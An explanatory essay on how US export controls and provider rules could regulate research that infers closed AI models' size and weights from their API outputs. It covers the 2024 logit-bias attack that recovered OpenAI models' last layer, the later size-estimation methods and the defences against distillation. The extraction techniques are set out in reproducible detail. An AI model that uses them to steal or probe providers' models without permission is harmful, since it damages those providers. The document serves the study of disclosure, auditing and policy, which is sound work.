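# Regulating research that infers an AI model's properties from its outputs

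## What outputs reveal about a model, and how export controls work

Many of the most capable AI models are closed, meaning that their owners run them on computers they control and sell access. Customers can send questions and receive answers but cannot look inside the model. Researchers can still work out some of what the owners keep back by sending chosen queries and analysing the replies. They can learn things ranging from a rough estimate of a model's size to some of the actual numbers inside it. These methods are useful to academics, auditors and security researchers, but also to a company's competitors at home and abroad, which gives both companies and governments a reason to restrict them.

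A university researcher might query a closed model, infer its size and want to publish the figure. The model's owner might try to stop this by closing the researcher's account or going to court. The US government might regard the figure as sensitive technology and require a licence before anyone sends it abroad. It would most likely do so under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use items, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Whether these rules apply to the researcher depends on a few definitions and on what exactly the researcher has learned.

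### Closed models and three kinds of inference

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers it learns in training, and an architecture, which is the plan for combining them. Anyone with both has the working model. The owner of a closed model keeps both private and gives other people's programs access through an API (application programming interface), which receives queries and returns answers, usually for a fee. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, note that this arrangement gives the owner some protection, since users see only inputs and outputs. It also lets outsiders probe the model by querying it repeatedly and using each round of answers to design a more informative next round.

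How much an API reveals about a language model depends on what it returns. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes a score, or logit, for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. A chat window shows only the chosen text. An API that also returns logits or probabilities reveals much more, because the model computes its logits directly from its last layer of weights and an internal vector. The length of that vector, called the hidden dimension, is a clue to the size of the whole model.

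"Model extraction" is the usual umbrella term for inferring a model's properties from its outputs, and it covers activities with very different results.

A diner who times the dishes and estimates the number of cooks is doing something like property inference, which means learning a fact about a model, such as its size or architecture, from its behaviour. A competitor learns roughly how big a model it would need to match a rival. An auditor can check whether a provider has quietly swapped the advertised model for a smaller one. A security researcher learns which further attacks are worth trying. (The phrase has another use in computer security. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, apply it to attacks that gather information about a model's training data.)

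Parameter recovery reconstructs the values of some of a model's weights from its outputs. This gives a competitor little that it can run, because a fraction of the weights is not a working model. An auditor gets a precise fingerprint of the model, which could help show whether two services run the same one. A security researcher can use the recovered values to prove that the interface leaks information and to test whether a fix has worked.

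In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's outputs until it acquires similar abilities. This can take many queries, but the developer doesn't need to see how the original was built. Companies routinely distill their own models, and the disputes concern distillation without the owner's permission. It gives a competitor a usable substitute at a fraction of the original cost. Zhao and colleagues cite work that reproduced performance like that of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with minimal resources. An auditor can examine the copy's internals and test it freely, although it may have faults that the original lacks. Security researchers can practise attacks on the copy, but so can real attackers, and Zhao and colleagues list targeted attacks among the uses of extracted copies.

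An owner therefore has far more to lose from distillation than from an estimate of its model's size. But the owner sees all of these activities as API queries, so a rule that describes only the querying may restrict auditors as well as competitors.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

People often describe this kind of research as dual-use, a term with both a legal and an ethical meaning. In export law, a dual-use item has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. BIS's *General Information*, the opening part of the EAR, gives this definition and explains that the regulations also cover purely civilian items and some exclusively military ones. The EAR may therefore apply to a finding even if it has no military use.

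In research ethics, knowledge is dual-use if it can help or harm depending on who uses it, whether or not it appears on a government list. The standard examples come from biology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the biological expertise of advanced AI models could help laboratories develop new therapies but could also help someone design a weapon. A method for inferring a closed model's size is almost by definition dual-use in this sense, because both auditors and competitors can use the measurement. That does not by itself make the method, or the measurement, an item that BIS controls.

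### How the Export Administration Regulations work

Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the term covers items in the United States, items of US origin anywhere in the world, and certain foreign products with US content or made with US technology. Items outside this scope carry no obligations under the EAR, and BIS notes that a relatively small percentage of the exports it regulates require a licence application.

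The EAR cover information that counts as "technology", which BIS defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, or for operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing it. Technology can take any form, including conversations, diagrams, formulae, tables and whatever a person learns by looking at something. Information that isn't necessary for one of these purposes is not subject to the EAR, apart from separate rules on boycotts. A closed model's hidden dimension might interest a company that is building a rival, but it is far from obvious that the company needs it. A complete set of weights, by contrast, is necessary for running the model.

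**Export and deemed export.** Shipping or transmitting something out of the United States is an export, even if it is sent by email. Under section 734.13 of the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is also an export, which BIS deems to be made to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian, which is legally an export to Canada. The rule matters a great deal to laboratories because they employ people from many countries and expect them to talk to each other.

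Section 734.15 describes two kinds of **release**. A foreign person's inspection of an item, visual or otherwise, is a release if it reveals technology or source code subject to the EAR. An oral or written exchange of such technology or source code with a foreign person is also a release. Anyone who causes a release by using a password or similar access information needs the same authorisation that an export would need.

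Much depends on the word "reveals". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a June 2026 order restricting access to two of Anthropic's models, cites BIS's 2016 explanation that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. The order brought into dispute whether a reply from a closed model reveals the technology behind it. When a researcher explains an unpublished finding to a foreign co-author, that is plainly an exchange, but it remains open whether the finding is technology within the scope of the EAR.

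**The control list.** Whether technology subject to the EAR needs an export licence depends first on the Commerce Control List. According to BIS's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure*, the list has ten categories, numbered from 0 for nuclear items to 9 for aerospace, with computers at 4. Each category has the same five groups: equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first two characters give its category and group. In 3E991, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology, while 991 falls in a range that BIS uses for anti-terrorism and some other controls. The entry also gives the reasons for control, which the exporter checks against a country chart to see whether the destination requires a licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but not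 on the list are labelled EAR99, and most need no licence unless the destination, recipient or intended use raises a problem.

**Company-specific letters.** BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company, without changing the list, by sending what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Under section 744.22, for instance, BIS may notify a company that certain exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries. It then reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

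These letters have become broader. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) describes letters that BIS reportedly sent in May 2025 to three makers of chip-design software. One recipient, Cadence, disclosed that it now needed a licence to export software and technology under 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China. Earlier letters had typically named particular customers, and the law firm considered it novel to treat a whole country as the diversion risk. A month before the May letters, BIS had used such a letter against exports of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. A letter binds only its recipient, but ignoring it is the same violation as ignoring a published licence requirement. This is convenient for a government in a hurry, because it has no public rule to draft and only one company to notify.

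**The Entity List.** Other controls depend on who receives the item. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports of specified items need a licence, and BIS's *What is the Entity List?* includes research institutions among the parties that can be listed. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides which parties to add or remove. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It later suspended this change, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027.

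### The exclusions for published information and fundamental research

The control list, the letters and the Entity List all apply to items subject to the EAR. Two exclusions remove large bodies of information from that scope, and they matter more to a researcher than any single entry on the control list.

The published-information exclusion, in section 734.7, covers unclassified technology and software available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting the material on an open website or presenting it at a conference that the interested public can generally attend is enough. A manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers also qualifies, provided that the author intends the information to become public if the journal accepts it. The exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that are ready for use in making firearms.

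The fundamental research exclusion, in section 734.8, protects work before publication. It applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics of the kind that people ordinarily publish and share broadly, as long as the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Results that they intend to publish are not subject to the EAR, so a laboratory can discuss them with foreign students before there is a paper. A decision to keep the results secret ends the protection, but a sponsor may check a draft for confidential information that it supplied, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without ending it. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so any controlled technology that a company gives a laboratory for the work remains controlled.

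Neither definition depends on whether the subject of the research wanted the facts made public. This makes an extraction paper an awkward case, because it would publish something another party has kept secret.

### Four things a rule can restrict

"Regulating extraction research" can mean at least four things, which bind different people and take effect at different moments.

| What the rule restricts | Who has to comply | Example |
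|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The provider, in most cases | An order to deny certain users the service |
| The act of querying | The user | A contract term that forbids attempts to extract the model |
| The result | Whoever holds it | A licence requirement for sending recovered weights to a laboratory abroad |
| Publication of the result | The author, and perhaps the journal or website | A duty to obtain official approval before a paper appears |

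Restrictions on access are the easiest to enforce, since one company can apply them by closing accounts, but they are also the least selective, because they block auditing and ordinary use along with distillation. BIS (2026) recently took a similar approach to computing power, announcing an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as November 19. The rule requires a licence for advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in arms-embargoed countries, including China. It applies to access to the hardware behind a service, which differs from querying another company's closed model.

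In principle, a restriction on querying does not affect ordinary customers, but someone must decide which queries are improper. Providers can monitor traffic for suspicious patterns, as Zhao and colleagues describe, but a pattern is weak evidence of purpose because an auditor and a competitor may send the same ten thousand questions.

A rule about results can make finer distinctions, because a size estimate, a layer of weights and a distilled model are easy to tell apart once they exist. Export controls are best suited to such results, because there is an identifiable item and someone who wants to send it to someone else. They fit publication less well, because a licence requirement would have to apply before the paper came out. Information already available to the public without restriction is no longer subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

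## The 2024 recovery of a production model's last layer

In March 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which describes a way to calculate some of a closed language model's weights from its answers. They used it on models in OpenAI's API and recovered the entire last layer of two of them for less than $20 in fees. They describe this as the first time anyone had extracted any precise information from a deployed model of this type.

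Model extraction was already a field of research. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, introduced attacks that copied simple models, such as decision trees, from commercial services run by Amazon and BigML. Later researchers made exact copies of small neural networks, but only under conditions that no commercial language model meets. In a 2025 podcast interview, Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*, Carlini says his own method from 2020 needed a network at most three layers deep and 32 units wide, with very precise numerical inputs and outputs. The 2024 attack starts at a network's output, whereas these attacks on small networks started at the input and worked forwards.

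### Counting the dimensions of the answers

A language model finishes its work on a prompt with a multiplication. By then it has turned the prompt into an internal vector *h*, whose length *d* is the hidden dimension. It multiplies this vector by a matrix *W*, which has *d* columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the vector of logits:

*z = Wh*

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. The smallest version of Meta's open LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so it computes the 32,000 scores in each answer from only 4,096 numbers. The scores therefore cannot all vary independently, and the pattern in how they vary reveals the hidden dimension.

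A toy model with six tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows how this works. For each token, the table gives its row of *W* and its logits for four prompts, A to D. The internal vector for each prompt is at the top.

| Token | Row of *W* | A: *h* = (1, 2) | B: *h* = (3, 1) | C: *h* = (2, −1) | D: *h* = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
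| ran | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| sat | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| the | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| a | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | −4 | 2 |

For instance, the score for "ran" after prompt A is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. An outsider sees only the numbers in the last four columns. The scores for A and B look unrelated, but C's scores are B's minus A's, and D's are A's plus B's. The scores for any further prompt will also be a mixture of A's and B's, because every vector of length two is some mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by *W* preserves the mixture. After enough prompts, the outsider can conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

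The matrix of these answers has rank two. Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank cannot exceed the hidden dimension. The rank equals the hidden dimension if the columns of *W* are independent and the prompts are varied enough for their internal vectors to span all *d* dimensions.

Real answers contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of others. The researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how far a set of vectors extends in each of several independent directions. For the four toy answers, the singular values are about 17.7, 6.8, 0 and 0. Rounding would turn the zeros into very small numbers. The hidden dimension is the number of values before the sharpest drop.

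Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open models, whose dimensions they could look up. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with the number of prompts until it reached about that size, so fewer prompts could not reveal the dimension. The method's estimate was within one of the true dimension for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 directions at its usual numerical precision.

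### Recovering the layer, and why the method stops there

The outsider can also use the same answers to build a substitute for the weight matrix *W*. In the toy example, the substitute consists of columns A and B side by side. Prompt A then has the internal vector (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (−1, 1). The substitute produces exactly the right scores for every prompt, although its entries differ from those of the real matrix.

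The substitute is the real matrix *W* multiplied by some invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*. No one can find *G* from the answers, because (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh* whatever *G* is. If an engineer doubled the first column of *W* and adjusted the earlier layers so that the first entry of every internal vector was half as large, customers would see no difference. The researchers therefore say they recover the layer "up to symmetries". They prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable for the usual designs of transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

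With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a hidden dimension of 2,048, *W* contains about 102 million numbers, but only the roughly 4 million in *G* remain unknown. In principle the ambiguity is even smaller, because the normalisation steps in real transformers rule out every *G* except rotations and reflections. The researchers had no efficient way to use this.

The layer before the last one is much harder to recover. The counting argument works because *W* only multiplies, so if one internal vector equals B minus A, its output equals B's output minus A's. Earlier layers contain non-linear functions, which do not preserve combinations in this way. In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers write that a single non-linearity would break the attack and that extending it directly to the whole model is probably impossible, though they hoped somebody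 would find a different route. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) later studied, in theory, whether an efficient algorithm could use queries to copy a whole language model of a simplified kind.

### Extracting scores that the interface hides

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned a full set of logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let users supply a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100 that the system added to the logits of tokens they chose. Developers use this to ban words or steer the output.

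With both features, a researcher can recover every token's score. The researcher adds the same large bias to four unlikely tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside the model's original top token. Each returned log-probability is the token's score, plus any bias, minus a term that is the same for all five. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that term. If the bias is 100 and the log-probabilities are −1.5 for a boosted token and −98 for the original top token, the boosted token is ahead by 96.5, so its score without the bias is 3.5 below the top token's. The researcher repeats this for the remaining tokens, four at a time, and then moves on to a new prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attack needs more prompts than the hidden dimension *d*. Measuring only the dimension takes fewer queries, because scores for slightly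 more than *d* tokens are enough.

The queries are only a few tokens long, however, and so the bills were small:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

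OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. It also helped to check the recovered layers of ada and babbage, which matched the real ones almost perfectly once the researchers allowed for *G*. For the other three models, Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of recovering the layer but did not recover it, to protect the weights. Their headline figure of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo applies to the cheaper of the two versions.

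The table includes both property inference and parameter recovery. The provider sees the same kind of query in either case; recovering the layer just takes about ten times as many.

It is unclear how much harm the recovered layer could do. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it, but thought it might help with other attacks. They left open whether such methods threaten developers more than distillation already does.

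### A second group with the same idea

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta at the University of Southern California had independently found the same weakness. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (March 14, 2024), starts from the same low-rank argument but focuses mainly on what customers can do with it.

The space that contains all of a model's answers, called its "image", works as a signature. Pythia's developers have released snapshots of their models from different stages of training. An answer from one snapshot of a small Pythia model fitted only that snapshot's image, and not even the images of the snapshots just before and after it. An auditor can therefore identify the model behind an API. If the scores change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the image changes completely,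 the provider has retrained or replaced the model. The same test can expose a company selling access to somebody else's open model in breach of its licence, although a little extra training would evade the test.

A provider could also falsify the measurement, so an auditor can't rely on a size estimate if the provider has a reason to fake it. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by padding its last layer with extra dimensions that carry only noise, which is one of the defences they propose.

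Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 answers from version 0125 and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and corrupted answers can only raise the estimate. Because known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, the researchers suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo has a similar number of active parameters. The total could be much higher if the model used only some of its parameters for each token.

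This was very close to the information that Carlini and colleagues were withholding. The two numbers described different versions of the model, and the published one was an informed guess, whereas OpenAI had confirmed the withheld one. But a competitor could now learn GPT-3.5's approximate width from a public paper.

Carlini and colleagues treat the discovery as a vulnerability and devote a section to defences, whereas Finlayson and colleagues would rather providers saw it as a feature, because it lets customers check what they are paying for. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the hidden dimension does not help a competitor improve its own model, and that the method's benefits outweigh its harm to providers.

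### From permission to publication

The Google-led group had thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November.

In Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, another podcast interview, Carlini recalls that Google's lawyers at first refused to let the researchers test the attack on OpenAI's products, then said they would agree if OpenAI did. OpenAI consented on condition that the researchers delete the data afterwards, and Carlini asked that its general counsel put this in writing. According to Metacast, the group then ran the attack on an isolated virtual machine.

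In December 2023, the researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. They then waited 90 days, as is customary in software security. Google changed its API after that period, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the paper came out later that month. It later won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini* (2024).

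The waiting period is a compromise that security researchers reached after a long dispute. Carlini explains in the Metacast interview that some researchers used to publish every flaw immediately, while others told only the company responsible and kept the flaw secret even after it was fixed. Under the compromise, now called coordinated disclosure, the company gets a fixed period to protect its users, and then the researcher publishes whether or not it has done so. Carlini says many companies would never fix the flaw without a deadline. The period can vary. Google's security team allows seven days if criminals are already using a flaw, and Intel had much longer than 90 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors.

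Carlini is less sure that coordinated disclosure suits machine learning in general. A waiting period does little good if nobody knows how to fix the problem. For example, researchers have tried for ten years to stop altered images from fooling classifiers, without success. The last-layer attack suited coordinated disclosure because a small API change could make the attack much more expensive.

That change also caused problems for other people. Since March 3, a logit bias has no longer affected the log-probabilities that OpenAI's API reports, though it still affects which token the model chooses. One user in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, had been using the bias to compare the probabilities of a few chosen tokens and asked for a way around the change. In a second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user traced the change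 to the paper. Companies such as Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so they had nothing to fix.

The change also did not make the attack impossible. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can reconstruct the scores without log-probabilities, by adjusting the bias until a given token just becomes the model's top-ranked token. Their best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query for the original method. Other researchers later found ways to estimate a model's size through even more restricted interfaces.

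### Who decided what to publish

The researchers mention no public authority in their account of these events. They, Google's lawyers and OpenAI decided among themselves what the group could do and what the public would learn.

The paper gives the method in enough detail for a competent reader to repeat it, along with the proofs, the costs, a list of defences and the hidden dimensions of three older models. OpenAI had never confirmed those dimensions but was retiring the models, so the authors considered disclosure harmless. They argue that keeping the method secret would have protected nobody, because the weakness exists whether or not anyone reports it and others were likely to find it. Finlayson and colleagues did find it within the month.

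The group withheld the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request, and deleted the data from its attacks. It also did not name one or two other vulnerable companies, which had asked for anonymity. Carlini joked in the Metacast interview that the people who know the size of GPT-3.5 are OpenAI's current and former employees and himself.

Deleting the GPT-3.5 data limited the research slightly. The researchers later worked out how to tell from the same kind of data which of two common normalisation methods a model uses, and they could try this on ada and babbage but no longer on GPT-3.5. The deletion also means that outsiders have to take the withheld results on trust, although OpenAI's confirmation makes that easier. A promise of secrecy might have legal consequences too, since the EAR's fundamental research exclusion applies only if researchers accept no such restrictions.

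This worked well as self-regulation. Users got a fix before the attack became public, other researchers got the method, and OpenAI kept secret the numbers it cared about most. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The researchers worked at a large company with its own lawyers and knew people at OpenAI, where one of their co-authors worked. A doctoral student with the same idea might not have received a reply.

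OpenAI could also have refused. Google's lawyers had made OpenAI's consent a condition, so the DeepMind researchers could not have attacked its models, and there would be no figures for ada, babbage and GPT-3.5. The method would almost certainly have been published anyway, with the six open models as evidence. The result might have resembled the paper's treatment of Google's own PaLM-2. The paper names PaLM-2 as vulnerable but gives no dimension for it, because OpenAI's models were the only commercial ones the group had advance permission to attack.

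The provider could therefore prevent this group from testing its models, or attach conditions to the results, without giving a reason. But doing nothing would not stop publication of the method, because the 90 days would run out. The provider's agreement with the group also didn't bind anyone else, so Finlayson and colleagues were free to publish their estimate.

This division of power is reasonable for a security flaw, because the company and the researchers both want the flaw fixed. It works poorly for audits, because a provider that has secretly replaced an advertised model with a cheaper one has a strong reason to refuse permission. Auditors who need permission will therefore learn the least about the companies that most need checking.

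## Estimating a model's size after providers restricted their interfaces

The API restrictions of 2024 made exact measurement much more expensive, but three papers from 2026 still estimate a model's size through narrower interfaces. The first paper's method measures the model's internal dimensions, but it is very expensive. The other two methods need only text and estimate the model's size from how much it has memorised. All three give much rougher results than the 2024 method, which found the exact hidden dimensions of OpenAI models.

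### NightVision: sampled probabilities and response times

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called NightVision. Most of the researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US government funded the research in whole or in part. The method assumes an API that returns the log-probability of each token the model produces but nothing about the alternatives. The user can also measure response times, which a provider cannot easily hide.

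As in 2024, the hidden dimension limits how freely the scores can vary. To see this limit, a researcher needs scores for the same tokens after many prompts. But without a logit bias, a token's score appears only when the model outputs that token. NightVision therefore uses meaningless prompts, after which no token is much more likely than the others, and samples the model's response to each prompt many times. The researchers drop the prompts and tokens with the most missing scores until they have a complete table, and then estimate the table's rank. The singular values no longer fall sharply at the hidden dimension, so the software looks for a bend in the smooth curve they form.

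The response times give the model's depth, which is its number of layers. Before a model writes anything, it has to process the whole prompt. For long prompts, Ellis and colleagues approximate the time this takes as

*T ≈ βLℓ²d + α*

where *L* is the depth, *ℓ* the length of the prompt and *d* the hidden dimension. The researchers fit *β* and *α* on open models of known depth, insert their estimate of *d* and solve for *L*. If *d* is 20% too high, *L* comes out about 17% too low. They then calculate the parameter count from *d* and *L*, on the assumption that the model is built like Meta's Llama.

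Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For models above three billion parameters, the depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, but this figure assumes that the researcher already knows the true hidden dimension, which an outsider would not. When they used their own estimates throughout, on models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for the depth and 65% for the parameter count. Even the largest number of samples was too small for Llama 3.1 8B. Its hidden dimension is 4,096, but the software's search range ended at 3,077.

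NightVision needs more than 2×10¹¹ tokens for models with billions of parameters, with a median of about 4×10¹¹. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, it costs at least $200,000 and typically about $400,000. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models for less than $20, so the cost has risen at least ten thousandfold.

Those two models were small, however, and the gap is narrower when both methods are applied to the same model. Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 100,000, the older method would use about 13.6 billion tokens, costing $13,600 at the same price. NightVision would use about 33 times as many, costing roughly $450,000, and its estimate would only be within 30% of the true value.

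This would also be hard to do unnoticed. The largest runs sampled 20,000 prompts a million times each. Those 20 billion queries would take about 230 days at a thousand a second.

Ellis and colleagues ran all their tests on their own hardware and acknowledge that they have not tested varied serving environments. A commercial service shares its machines among many customers, which could disturb the timings. Some APIs also return no probabilities, and the first stage of NightVision cannot start without them.

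### Judging size by what a model has memorised

A model stores what it memorises in its weights, which have limited capacity. Morris et al. (2025) estimate that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. Larger models can therefore retain more of the rare facts and phrases in their training data, and an outsider can test how much a model has retained by asking it ordinary questions.

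*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. The hardest questions are about facts such as the founding years of obscure institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. A model cannot work out these answers by reasoning, so better training methods should not make a small model look large. Li's data support this. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, newer models did not score measurably better than older ones of the same size, although they did much better on reasoning tests.

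Li first asked 93 open models of known size the questions. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, so Li could use this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score. To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size using the trend in the others. Half of the predictions were within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual size, and 86% were within a factor of three.

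Li then estimated the sizes of 97 closed models, with a margin of error of about a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The central estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two calibration points are at a trillion parameters or more, so the highest estimates are largely extrapolation.

The estimates are also very sensitive to scoring, because a difference of eight percentage points in accuracy changes the inferred size by a factor of 3.2. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC re-ran the analysis in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, and found two faults. Li's code deducted marks for wrong answers but, contrary to the paper's description, raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero. This raised small models' scores,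 because they guess more, and flattened the line relating accuracy to size, so each extra point of accuracy implied a larger increase in size. Also, 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Correcting both faults reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which Sturb and LawrenceC do not consider reliable either.

Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The current version leaves out 89 faulty questions and no longer penalises wrong answers. As a result, one model has received estimates of 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion parameters from nearly the same data, which is a good reason not to quote any of them alone.

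Refusals can make a model seem smaller than it is, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that does not have the answer. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats the figures for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a lower bound on a model's size. The test gives a model short fragments from 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and asks for the next word. Almost every developer trains on these texts, so differences in recall should mainly reflect size. Nikolić calculates two bounds and keeps the higher one. The first is half the size predicted by a curve fitted to 19 open models. The second is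 the size of the largest of those models that the tested model clearly outperforms.

When Nikolić tested the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, its lower bounds were all correct but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For closed models, the method gives lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Testing a model takes a few million tokens, which costs a few dollars at $1 per million.

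Nikolić's bound for GPT-3.5-turbo is 9 billion total parameters, which is compatible with Finlayson and colleagues' 2024 estimate of about 7 billion active parameters.

| Method | What the API must return | Open models tested | Closed commercial models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NightVision | Log-probability of each sampled token, with response times | 32 | None |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | Text | 93 for calibration | 97 |
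| Nikolić's lower bounds | Text, with reasoning switched off | 35 | 21 |

OpenAI confirmed the 2024 measurements. Neither Li nor Nikolić reports similar confirmation, so the case for their figures for closed models depends on how well the methods work on open models.

### Defences against copying

Providers also restrict their interfaces to prevent distillation, which is much harder to stop. The benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten defences against six distillation attacks but did not test size inference.

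No type of defence worked reliably across the attacks. Two detectors flagged an attack that generates its own follow-up questions, but queries drawn from existing question sets looked much like ordinary use. Altering the answers to make them worse training material made some attacks less effective but barely affected others. Other defences embed a hidden signal that the copy is supposed to inherit, but the signal often could not be found in the copy. Paraphrasing the answers before training weakened one of these signals, though the copy also resembled the original less. A test meant to show whether one model derives from another did not consistently rank real copies above unrelated models.

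All six attacks use only text, so hiding probabilities does nothing against them. A competitor could learn more from an API that returned probabilities, but the restriction hinders people who want to measure a model more than people who want to copy it.

Liu and colleagues used open models from Meta and Alibaba and chose not to target proprietary production services. This was a responsible choice because, as they note, attack code can help people imitate models without permission. However, the benchmark therefore cannot measure how well commercial providers' own monitoring works, which a legislator would need to know before deciding whether providers need more legal protection. Li and Nikolić did query commercial models, through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models in one place.

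### What outsiders lose

Finlayson and colleagues' signature test, one of the best auditing tools, needs scores for many tokens per answer, so the 2024 changes made it unusable soon after its invention. Text is a weaker substitute for some purposes. For example, a provider can save money by quantising a model (storing its weights less precisely). Li cites research by Cai and colleagues in which statistical tests on text failed to detect this about half the time.

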